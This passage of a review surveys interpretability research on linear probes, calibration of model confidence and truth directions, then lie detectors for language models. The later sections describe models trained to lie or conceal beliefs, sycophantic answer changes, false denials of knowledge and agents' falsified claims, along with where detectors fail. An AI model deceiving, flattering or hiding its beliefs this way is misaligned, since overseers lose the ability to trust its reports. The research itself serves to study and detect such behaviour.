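Probes can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with what the model knows:

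- **An old probe.** Anchored reinforcement learning rotated the directions that represented case by between 20 and 77 degrees. A probe from the pretrained network then failed, although a newly trained one found the information intact. An auditor therefore has to retrain the probe for each version of a model.
- **A penalty on large weights.** Many probes have one to prevent overfitting. Li and colleagues shrank a belief to 3% of its original scale without removing any information. A probe with no penalty still had an $R^2$ of 0.954, while a penalised probe fell to 0.139.
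- **Too little training.** On the pretrained network, a new readout took 154 to 244 steps to learn a task that depends on case. After supervised fine-tuning, 2,000 steps were not enough.

An auditor who finds nothing has much weaker evidence than one who finds something. The test would also be hard to repeat on natural text. Li and colleagues could generate pairs of histories that differed only in the information they were studying, but few real documents come in such pairs. Their exact results apply to small networks that make a single choice, and nobody has measured how large these effects are when companies post-train models for ordinary tasks.

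### Better beliefs and better decisions

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies a more familiar task. An assistant recommends one of three flights to a user without knowing their preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. The user then reveals which flight they prefer, and this repeats for five rounds. A program that applies Bayes' rule can calculate the best recommendation at each round. Even this program matches the user's choice only 81% of the time in the last round, because four earlier choices do not fully reveal the user's preferences.

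One version of Gemma-2-9B was trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes, and another on the right answers, which were the users' actual choices. In the last round, the first version agreed with the program 84% of the time and the second 69%. Training on the program's informed guesses produced better inference than training on the right answers. A plausible reason is that the right answer often depends on preferences the user has not yet revealed, whereas the program's guess always follows from the evidence.

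Linear probes recovered the program's beliefs about the user's preferences from both models, and more accurately from the Bayesian-trained one. But within each model, the accuracy of the decoded beliefs did not predict how closely the model's probabilities for the three flights matched the program's. Tsvilodub and colleagues warn against concluding from this that beliefs don't matter. The models failed most often when the program was uncertain which flight was best, and accurate beliefs do not determine which one to choose when the flights are almost equally good.

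They therefore edited the beliefs directly. To make a model believe that the user disliked long flights, for example, they averaged its activations over 500 conversations with such users and mixed the average into its activations in a new conversation. They then checked whether the model's recommendation changed when, and only when, the program's would. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.5 on this test. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77 and the other 0.52, so only the first clearly used its beliefs. The method may explain part of the gap, because the researchers chose which layers and tokens to edit by testing the Bayesian-trained model.

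The edit worked only when it covered many tokens and several layers, and it worked best in the middle layers. Editing the upper layers had no effect, although probes could still read the beliefs there. An auditor who tested only one layer or token could easily have concluded that the model did not use its beliefs.

The Bayesian program also chose flights using the beliefs that the probes had decoded. For the Bayesian-trained model, this raised agreement with the program's own recommendations by only two percentage points, to 86%. For the other model, agreement rose by nine points, to 78%, so that model had represented useful information about the user that its recommendations did not fully reflect. Putting the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs into the other model raised the latter's score on the editing test from 0.52 to 0.61, still well short of 0.77. The other model therefore had worse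 beliefs and also made worse use of them.

The evidence that models use their beliefs varies between models. Editing beliefs had a smaller effect in Llama-3.1-8B with the same Bayesian training, and almost none in Qwen-2.5-7B. For both models, though, the Bayesian-trained version agreed with the program more often than the version trained on users' actual choices. The Qwen model may compute its recommendations in some other way, or it may use its beliefs in a form that these edits did not change.

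## Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

In the flight-booking experiment, a program could calculate the correct beliefs at every round. Without such a program, researchers have to compare a model's confidence with how often it is right over many answers.

### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose a forecaster predicts ten events. She gives five of them a 90% chance, and four of those happen. She gives the other five a 50% chance, and one happens.

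The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts forecasts into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin $b$ by its share of the $N$ forecasts:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big| = \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.8 - 0.9| + \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.2 - 0.5| = 0.20$$

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between each forecast $p_i$ and its outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

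$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 = \frac{4(0.1)^2 + 1(0.9)^2 + 5(0.5)^2}{10} = 0.21$$

Lower is better for both. *Discrimination* is how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't. The ten events make 25 such pairs. Sixteen are in the right order and eight are tied, and ties count as half, so the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

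| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 90% for five events, 50% for five | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Says 50% for all ten | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Says 80% for the first five, 20% for the rest | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Half of the ten events happened, so a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated. But her forecasts are nearly useless because nobody can use them to tell which events to expect. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* reports the same problem with a real model. GPT-4o ranked as the best-calibrated model by ECE because its confidence and accuracy were both unvarying and happened to match.

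The Brier score penalises such a forecaster. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) expresses the score as calibration error minus resolution, which measures discrimination, plus a term that depends only on the base rate. The first forecaster in the table scores 0.05 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.21. For a forecaster that always states the base rate, the first two terms are zero and the score is 0.25.

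The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an event has a true chance $p$ and the forecaster says $c$, her expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

which is lowest when $c = p$. ECE has no such property, and as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out, it also depends on how the researcher chooses the bins. With wide bins, overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others.

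### Where the confidence comes from

One measure of a language model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. This works well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter or number. In free text, a model may split its probability between "the FBI" and "the Federal Bureau of Investigation", so the probability of either phrase understates its confidence in the answer.

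Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "80% sure". This works for any model and any question, and it's what users see. Finally, they can train a probe to predict from the model's activations whether its answer will be right.

These three measures can disagree widely. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared them on 1,000 trivia questions with Google's small model Gemma 3 4B. The model was right 57% of the time but stated near-maximum confidence in 98% of its answers, so its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554. The AUROC was 0.701 for a measure of how evenly the model spread probability across possible first tokens, and 0.837 for the best of six probes.

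### A forecaster that overstates its confidence

Forecasting is a good test of confidence because the answers don't exist yet when the model makes its predictions, but can be checked later. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that the company Eternis trained with reinforcement learning to predict news events. Each prompt contains a question, some background, usually five news articles, and a notice that a rule based on the Brier score will determine the model's reward. The model writes its reasoning, a short answer, and a probability that the answer is correct.

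The researchers collected ten responses to each of 302 test questions. When the model stated a probability below 0.5, it was nearly calibrated. Above 0.5, it was overconfident. Answers with a stated probability of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those with a stated probability of 0.75 were right only 44% of the time.

They then trained a probe on the model's activations at layer 21 of 36, using answers to other questions that a language model had marked as right or wrong. The probe combines information from the whole prompt and the written reasoning. Its ECE on the test questions was 0.044, less than half that of the stated probabilities. They repeated the experiment with two GLM models from the Chinese company Zhipu that had no special training in forecasting:

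| Model | ECE, probe | ECE, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model's activations contain a well-calibrated confidence that its stated probabilities distort. For Eternis-Forecaster, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the probe and the stated probabilities discriminate equally well. Anyone with the probe's training labels could remove much of the calibration error without examining any activations, by using a table that replaces a stated 93% with 70% and a stated 75% with 44%.

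The researchers adjusted stated confidence in this way in an experiment on mathematics problems. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence, the adjusted numbers had a slightly lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143. The probe still discriminated better than any other measure, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for token probabilities. Adjusting the numbers without changing their order can't improve AUROC, so a higher AUROC is stronger evidence than a lower ECE that a probe has found extra information. GLM-4.5-Air's probe still discriminated better after the researchers removed responses whose reasoning already contained a stated probability. In a similar check on GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's remaining advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

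The Eternis-Forecaster probe may also detect something simpler than a judgement about the answer. A probe that read only the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, reached an AUROC of about 0.76. The model was right on 86–94% of questions whose articles mentioned the correct answer and on 26–33% of the others, so a probe could do well by recognising easy questions.

### Whether the written reasoning reflects the evidence

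Sarfati and colleagues tested whether readers can check a model's forecast by reading the reasoning that comes with it. They removed one news article at a time from the prompts and compared the change in the stated probability with the change in the written reasoning. The two changes were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.215 over 1,303 removals.

In 460 cases the probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those, or 23%, the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the same prompt. In these cases, the article had apparently influenced the forecast without detectably changing the explanation. However, the researchers compared texts by their overlap in words and characters, which could miss a short but important change to the argument. They also averaged only three responses per prompt, so some of the shifts may be due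 to chance.

The results were more reassuring when the researchers added false evidence, because Eternis-Forecaster's reasoning was mostly open about its sources, though it judged them poorly. The researchers inserted one misleading article, written by another language model, into the prompts for 489 questions. The model accepted and cited the article on 81% of the questions, mentioned but resisted it on 15%, and followed it without citing it on only 2.5%.

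A correctness probe's output followed the forecast more closely than the reasoning did. Across both experiments, changes in the probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.565 with changes in the stated probability. In the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed, the probe's output moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. An auditor can use the probe to detect that something in the prompt mattered, but not to identify what it was.

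The reasoning may reveal little about the forecast, partly because the model largely forms the forecast before it reasons. When a larger version, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, had to answer immediately, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the test questions and stated almost the same confidence as when it reasoned first. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

### Internal confidence and stated confidence

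A model may fail to report information in its activations about whether it will be right. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for accuracy and stated confidence in the activations of three open models with seven to eight billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times to measure how often a model got it right, then trained one linear probe to predict this accuracy and another to predict the confidence the model stated when asked.

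Both probes worked but relied on different directions in the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between them was below 0.04 at every layer (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The researchers infer that the model stores its chance of being right separately from the confidence it will state. As with the chess networks, a near-right angle is weak evidence that the two signals are unconnected. Two probes can also read overlapping information along different directions.

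Miao and Ungar found clearer evidence of a problem by comparing prompts. They computed one direction from the average difference in activations between high and low confidence, and another from the average difference between high and low accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the two directions partly agreed, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same response, they opposed each other at some layers, with a similarity as low as −0.63.

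Steering a model along the confidence direction also changes the confidence it states. On mathematics questions, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence ranged from 18% to 86% depending on which way it was steered. Miao and Ungar used a probe to read the models' expected accuracy and then steered their stated confidence to match, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. They did this in a separate run because steering a model while it was solving a problem made its answers worse.

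Internal confidence may influence a model's choices even when its stated confidence poorly matches its accuracy. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. The second prompt warned, falsely, that some questions might have no correct answer. Given that prompt, GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its token probabilities from the first round predicted its abstentions much better than question difficulty did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence, adjusted for calibration, was about 77%.

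To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards lower or higher confidence. The model abstained 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The researchers had built the steering direction by contrasting questions where the model's best answer was more probable relative to abstaining with questions where it was less probable. Steering may therefore have changed the model's preference for abstaining directly, as well as through confidence.

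A signal that drives abstention may be a poor guide to accuracy. In Gemma, a probe at the last token before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as the token probabilities. When steering made Gemma answer nearly three times as many questions, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59% to 54%. The probe did recover both stated and token-based confidence, which were only weakly correlated. Each helped predict abstention in all four models tested. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures are incomplete readings of a richer internal signal.

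### What post-training does to calibration

According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but post-training tends to worsen their calibration even as their accuracy improves. Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching frequencies, whereas most post-training rewards it for giving the best answer.

Anchored reinforcement learning multiplies the pretrained model's probability for each answer by $\exp(q/\beta)$, where $q$ is the expected reward and $\beta$ is the anchor strength. Suppose a pretrained model gives two possible answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, these match their true chances of being right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal trained model gives the first answer a probability of 92%, although that answer's chance of being right is still 60%.

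Making the reward depend on stated confidence could avoid this problem. One method rewards a response by $z - (c-z)^2$, where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier penalty, which should reward the model most for stating its actual confidence. But Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that this reward lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B without raising its AUROC. After training, the model's accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 10% lower.

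They trace this to how the model behaves before the training starts. Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces, so a model that hardly ever states 30% confidence gets little chance to learn when it should.

Wang and colleagues therefore add supervised fine-tuning beforehand, with examples spread evenly over the range of confidence. They sample 50 answers to each question and set the confidence for each answer halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the correctness of that answer (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model succeeds 60% of the time, its right answers get 80% and its wrong ones 30%, which still average 60% over all the samples. The model learns to copy the reasoning only from right answers.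 Across 16 benchmarks, the added training improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods, with similar accuracy.

Cacioli reached a similar conclusion after a failed experiment. He first fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B only on questions it usually got right, so almost every training example had a confidence of 95%. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509. In a second attempt, which he had not planned, he added questions the model usually got wrong, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. The model now gave a confidence of either 5% or 95%, but it was right 22% of the time when it gave 5% and 77% of the time when it gave 95%. It had learned to sort its answers into two groups but was still badly calibrated, and its accuracy fell by more than seven percentage points.

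### Results for frontier models

Developers of leading models publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none gave calibration results. Some outside tests do report calibration. Scale AI publishes a calibration error for each model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, though it ranks the models by accuracy.

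ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. One human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each. The last column of the table is the Brier score that each would have got by stating its overall accuracy every time, calculated here from the accuracy figures:

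| Forecaster | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
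| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with someone who guesses at random among the four options and always says 25%, for a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse than that. But the comparison is hard on models of middling accuracy, whose outcomes are more variable than those of a guesser who is wrong three times out of four. Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than the random guesser, yet its confidence was informative, since a constant number would have served it less well. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was worth no more than a constant, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's was much worse than one.

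Newer models match good human forecasters on some questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters scored only slightly higher than a team of the ten best AI systems, and that the difference could easily be due to chance. This result does not separate calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't, so it doesn't show whether these systems' 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time.

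The same generation of models can be badly calibrated about its own abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it judged it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. After they excluded problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 62%, but it resolved nine (10%), with proofs checked by computer. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time, or the roughly 0.09 by saying 10%.

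The model's ranking of the problems was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. It resolved four of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance of resolving, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician could use the estimates to decide what to try first, but not to predict how many attempts would succeed. With only nine successes, the AUROC is uncertain. The way the model chose the problems probably made its overconfidence look worse, because a list of problems with high estimates will contain many that it overestimated.

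### When the questions change

On easier tasks, models of this generation can look well calibrated or even underconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several of them a short chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were both right 97% of the time, but Sol's average stated confidence was 98% and Fable 5's was 89%. On a harder task with financial documents, adding irrelevant files lowered Fable 5's accuracy from 89% to 78%. Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence on this task whether they were right or wrong.

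Calibration therefore depends on the set of questions as well as the model, and this is true of probes too. The Eternis-Forecaster probe had an ECE of 0.044 on questions like those it was trained on, 0.064 on sports questions and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage. It was still better calibrated than the stated probabilities on both new sets, but its error on the Al Jazeera questions was about three times the first figure, so anyone relying on that figure would have trusted the probe too much.

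High confidence is especially hard to check. If a model gives 300 answers at 99.9% confidence and all are right, we can rule out only error rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% level. Other questions can never be settled, such as whether a plan that was never carried out would have been safe. A good record on questions that people can settle is some evidence about the rest, but the two kinds may differ in ways that make calibration worse.

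A correctness probe cannot fill this gap, because people have to supply the right answers as training labels. Those labels may also contain information that the model lacks. If a model firmly holds a common misconception, for example, the probe can learn from the labels that the model's answers on that topic are usually wrong. It may then output 20% for a claim that the model would repeat and act on without hesitation. That is a good estimate of the model's accuracy, but it doesn't show how strongly the model believes the claim.

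## Reading single beliefs from activations

A correctness probe can reflect what people know instead of what the model believes. To test whether the model itself believes a statement such as "Paris is in France", researchers usually train a *truth probe* on statements so well known that the model almost certainly agrees with the labels.

### How a truth probe works

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, built truth probes for four small language models. Their simplest dataset has 1,594 statements about where cities are, half of them true. They ran each statement through a model and recorded the residual stream at the final full stop, where attention can bring together information from the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a vector $h$ of 4,096 numbers at each layer. They subtracted the average vector $\mu$ and used 1,116 of the statements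 to fit a direction $w$ such that

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (h - \mu)}}$$

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Researchers call $w$ a *truth direction*. The other 478 statements test the probe.

From layer 4 of 32 onwards, the probe separated true from false statements about cities almost perfectly. But the test statements had the same form and topic as the training statements, so the probe might have learned something narrower than truth. A more demanding test uses statements with a different form or topic from those in training.

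In the early layers (4 to 10), the same probe had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", so it consistently ranked false statements above true ones. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would make the same mistakes. In the middle layers, the probe handled negation well.

Two early probes had already run into this difficulty. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on labelled statements. Herrmann and Levinstein report in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that these classifiers were right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but that the data contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added some, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even if the classifiers had trained on other negated sentences.

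Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. Their probe gives a probability $p^+$ to a statement and $p^-$ to its negation, and training minimises

$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 50% to both. Nobody has to know which statement is true. However, many features besides truth meet both conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of "most Westerners believe this", which usually holds for exactly one of a statement and its negation. They found that the method also failed when they rephrased sentences with negations.

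Later results are better, at least for simple sentences. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that whether a probe works on negated sentences depends more on the language model than on the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, the paper found that truth directions transfer well across simple logical changes to a sentence but less well to harder question-answering tasks.

### Knowledge in the model or in the probe

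A probe trained on labels might work out the answer itself from traces of the text in the activations. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) checked for this unusually thoroughly in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit. The model answered YES every time, but a linear probe on layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

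The problems came from 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 topics. The researchers trained the probe on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, for each structure in turn, so it could not succeed by memorising which structures went with which label. They also measured how well other sources of information separated the two groups:

| Source of information | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probe on layer 18 | 0.964 |
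| Probe on the first four layers | 0.60 at most |
| Probe, with the premises removed from the prompt | 0.817 |
| Probe, with premises from another problem | 0.828 |
| Overlap in words between premises and conclusion | 0.759 |
| A separate general-purpose text encoder | 0.642 |
| The model's own preference for YES over NO, without a probe | 0.887 |

The probe scored low on the first layers, which suggests that the model computes the verdict in its middle layers. A probe that did the reasoning itself would depend less on what those layers had added. The rows without the right premises show that much of the probe's success comes from recognising that an edited conclusion sounds implausible, whatever the premises. The clearest evidence of reasoning comes from conclusions where the edit swapped two roles but kept the same words. The probe scored 0.915 on these with the premises and 0.592 without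 them.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that the knowledge is in the model, because it involves no trained probe. A model choosing between YES and NO gives the answer with the higher score. Qwen3-0.6B scored YES higher on every problem, but by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above the point where its answer would switch to NO. Villuri and colleagues moved that point, using a single number fitted on other structures, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

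So the knowledge was hidden from anyone who read only the answers, but most of it was available in the output probabilities. In a four-billion-parameter model of the same family, the probe's advantage over those probabilities shrank to 0.989 against 0.979. A probe that beats a model's answers may therefore not have found anything that the outputs conceal, so it should be compared with the full output probabilities.

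The same team also checked that a probe could fail. They described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. The false positions were the true endpoints of other ants, so the position alone gave no clue to whether it was correct. With four to six moves, the probe scored 0.581, close to guessing. With two or three moves, it scored 0.704, compared with 0.587 for the output probabilities.

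Studies of free text need a different control, which is to compare the probes with simple features of the visible answer. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions and trained probes to predict which ones were correct. Ten such features, including length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes, because the models mostly failed by writing fragments. Without this comparison, a study can mistake signs of a visibly bad answer for hidden knowledge. Even in the controlled experiment, it is unclear whether the signal in layer 18 produces the model's preference for YES or NO, because the researchers did not edit the activations to find out.

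### Four conditions for belief

Information in a model may be too narrow, or have too little effect on what the model does, to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for belief, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy.** A probe for belief should usually give the right verdict on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because true beliefs should help to explain why a model performs well. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that fails this condition. The probe was the difference in activations between answering "yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?". Its AUROC was 0.549, where chance is 0.5, on questions that the models demonstrably could answer. Accuracy can't be the only condition, since researchers have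 to test it on settled facts, where a probe that tracked a property such as "easy to verify online" instead of truth could also be accurate.

**Coherence.** The verdicts should be logically consistent and stay the same when a statement is rephrased. Degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. The early-layer probe for cities fails this test because it marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

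**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading should work across subjects. Poulis and colleagues found a failure within a single subject. They trained a probe on statements that count how many of two cities are in a given country, and it scored 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the information was there, but along a different direction. Herrmann and Levinstein call this condition pragmatic because a model could track truth in many separate ways, but then nobody would know where to look for its belief about a new subject.

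**Use.** The model should rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. This is hard to test because beliefs affect behaviour only in combination with goals. A system with the goal of informing people and one with the goal of misleading them both benefit from accurate beliefs, but they will say different things.

One of the last two conditions can hold without the other. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. They also trained on all their datasets together and found directions that worked across all of them. They then searched a smaller Llama model for one general direction and for directions that worked in only one domain. They steered the model along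 each direction while it compared right and wrong answers to factual questions.

Steering along the domain-specific directions increased the model's preference for the right answer by an average of 0.05 on a logarithmic scale, while steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. The general direction is the only uniform one, but it fails this test of use, which most of the specific directions pass. The effects are small, and the test covered only factual questions. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, which would make it good for monitoring a model but poor for changing its behaviour.

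### When the model says something false on purpose

An auditor needs a truth probe most when a model's words and beliefs differ. Ying and colleagues collected cases where Llama-3.3-70B gave one answer to a science question when asked neutrally and another when the user claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on this flattery. They did somewhat better on models before post-training (0.74 for the 70-billion-parameter model, against 0.62 after). Post-training therefore seems to move flattery further from other falsehoods in the activations. Probes trained on examples of flattery detected it well.

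When a model plays a character, a probe could detect the character's belief or the model's own. von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer factual questions as 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They defined the model's own belief as the answer it consistently gave as an ordinary assistant, and kept only questions where that answer was correct. They first tested the probes on each answer following the prompt that had produced it. A probe could pass this test just by recognising the prompt, so the second test placed both the true and the false answer after the same character's prompt. A third test checked whether probes respond to instruction-following rather than truth. For example, one prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the test compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows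 it.

These are the AUROC scores on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the probes:

| Training data for the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Right answers that break an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts stated after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
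| True and false statements, some after orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first three probes have similar scores in the first column, and a less careful study would have accepted them. The researchers designed the fourth probe and included cases in its training data where the obedient answer was false, so its perfect score in the last column is expected. Its results on the characters are more impressive, because its training data contained no role-play. But there is always another possible confusion of this kind to test for. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the tests for obedience and two other confusions, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

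A detector can also respond to a reply's wording rather than to what the model knows. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied cases where models falsely deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. For Llama-3.3-70B, nearly all the lies were denials, so a detector that only checked whether a reply denied knowledge would have scored 0.916. The researchers therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all consisting of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer."

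One study looked for a direction in a model's activations that tracks whether the model knows an answer. It used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same denial of knowing the answer, which was a lie only for the first set. The resulting direction separated the lies from the honest denials clearly on two models, narrowly on a third and not at all on a fourth. However, the two sets of questions differed in more than whether anyone could answer them, since a classifier given only their text could tell them apart 95% of the time.

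All these tests assume that the model disbelieves what it says. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) argue that this is doubtful for many models that researchers have trained to lie. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat it without any belief. They therefore trained 13 models to hide something. To check that the models held the hidden beliefs, they kept only responses whose written reasoning clearly showed the belief. One model learned to treat the user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. It also used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, a task its training had not covered.

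A probe trained on honest and dishonest statements had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for, but only 0.52 on these models, where 0.5 is guessing. Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The first probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, so part of its failure came from a badly placed threshold, as with the model that always answered YES. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only responses in which that reasoning revealed the belief.

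To score a lie detector, researchers must already know what the model believes, and finding that out is itself a form of lie detection. The experiment can therefore test detectors only on lies that researchers can detect in some other way, and better engineering will not remove this limit. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may help as one tool among several but can't support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has that goal" with 95% confidence.

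A high AUROC can also hide poor performance at the low false-alarm rates that monitoring requires. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified claims by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of cases when its threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it flagged 1%. The activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts of Google's Gemini, so the probe responded to signs of falsification in the text and could not have detected Gemini's own beliefs.

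### Eliciting latent knowledge

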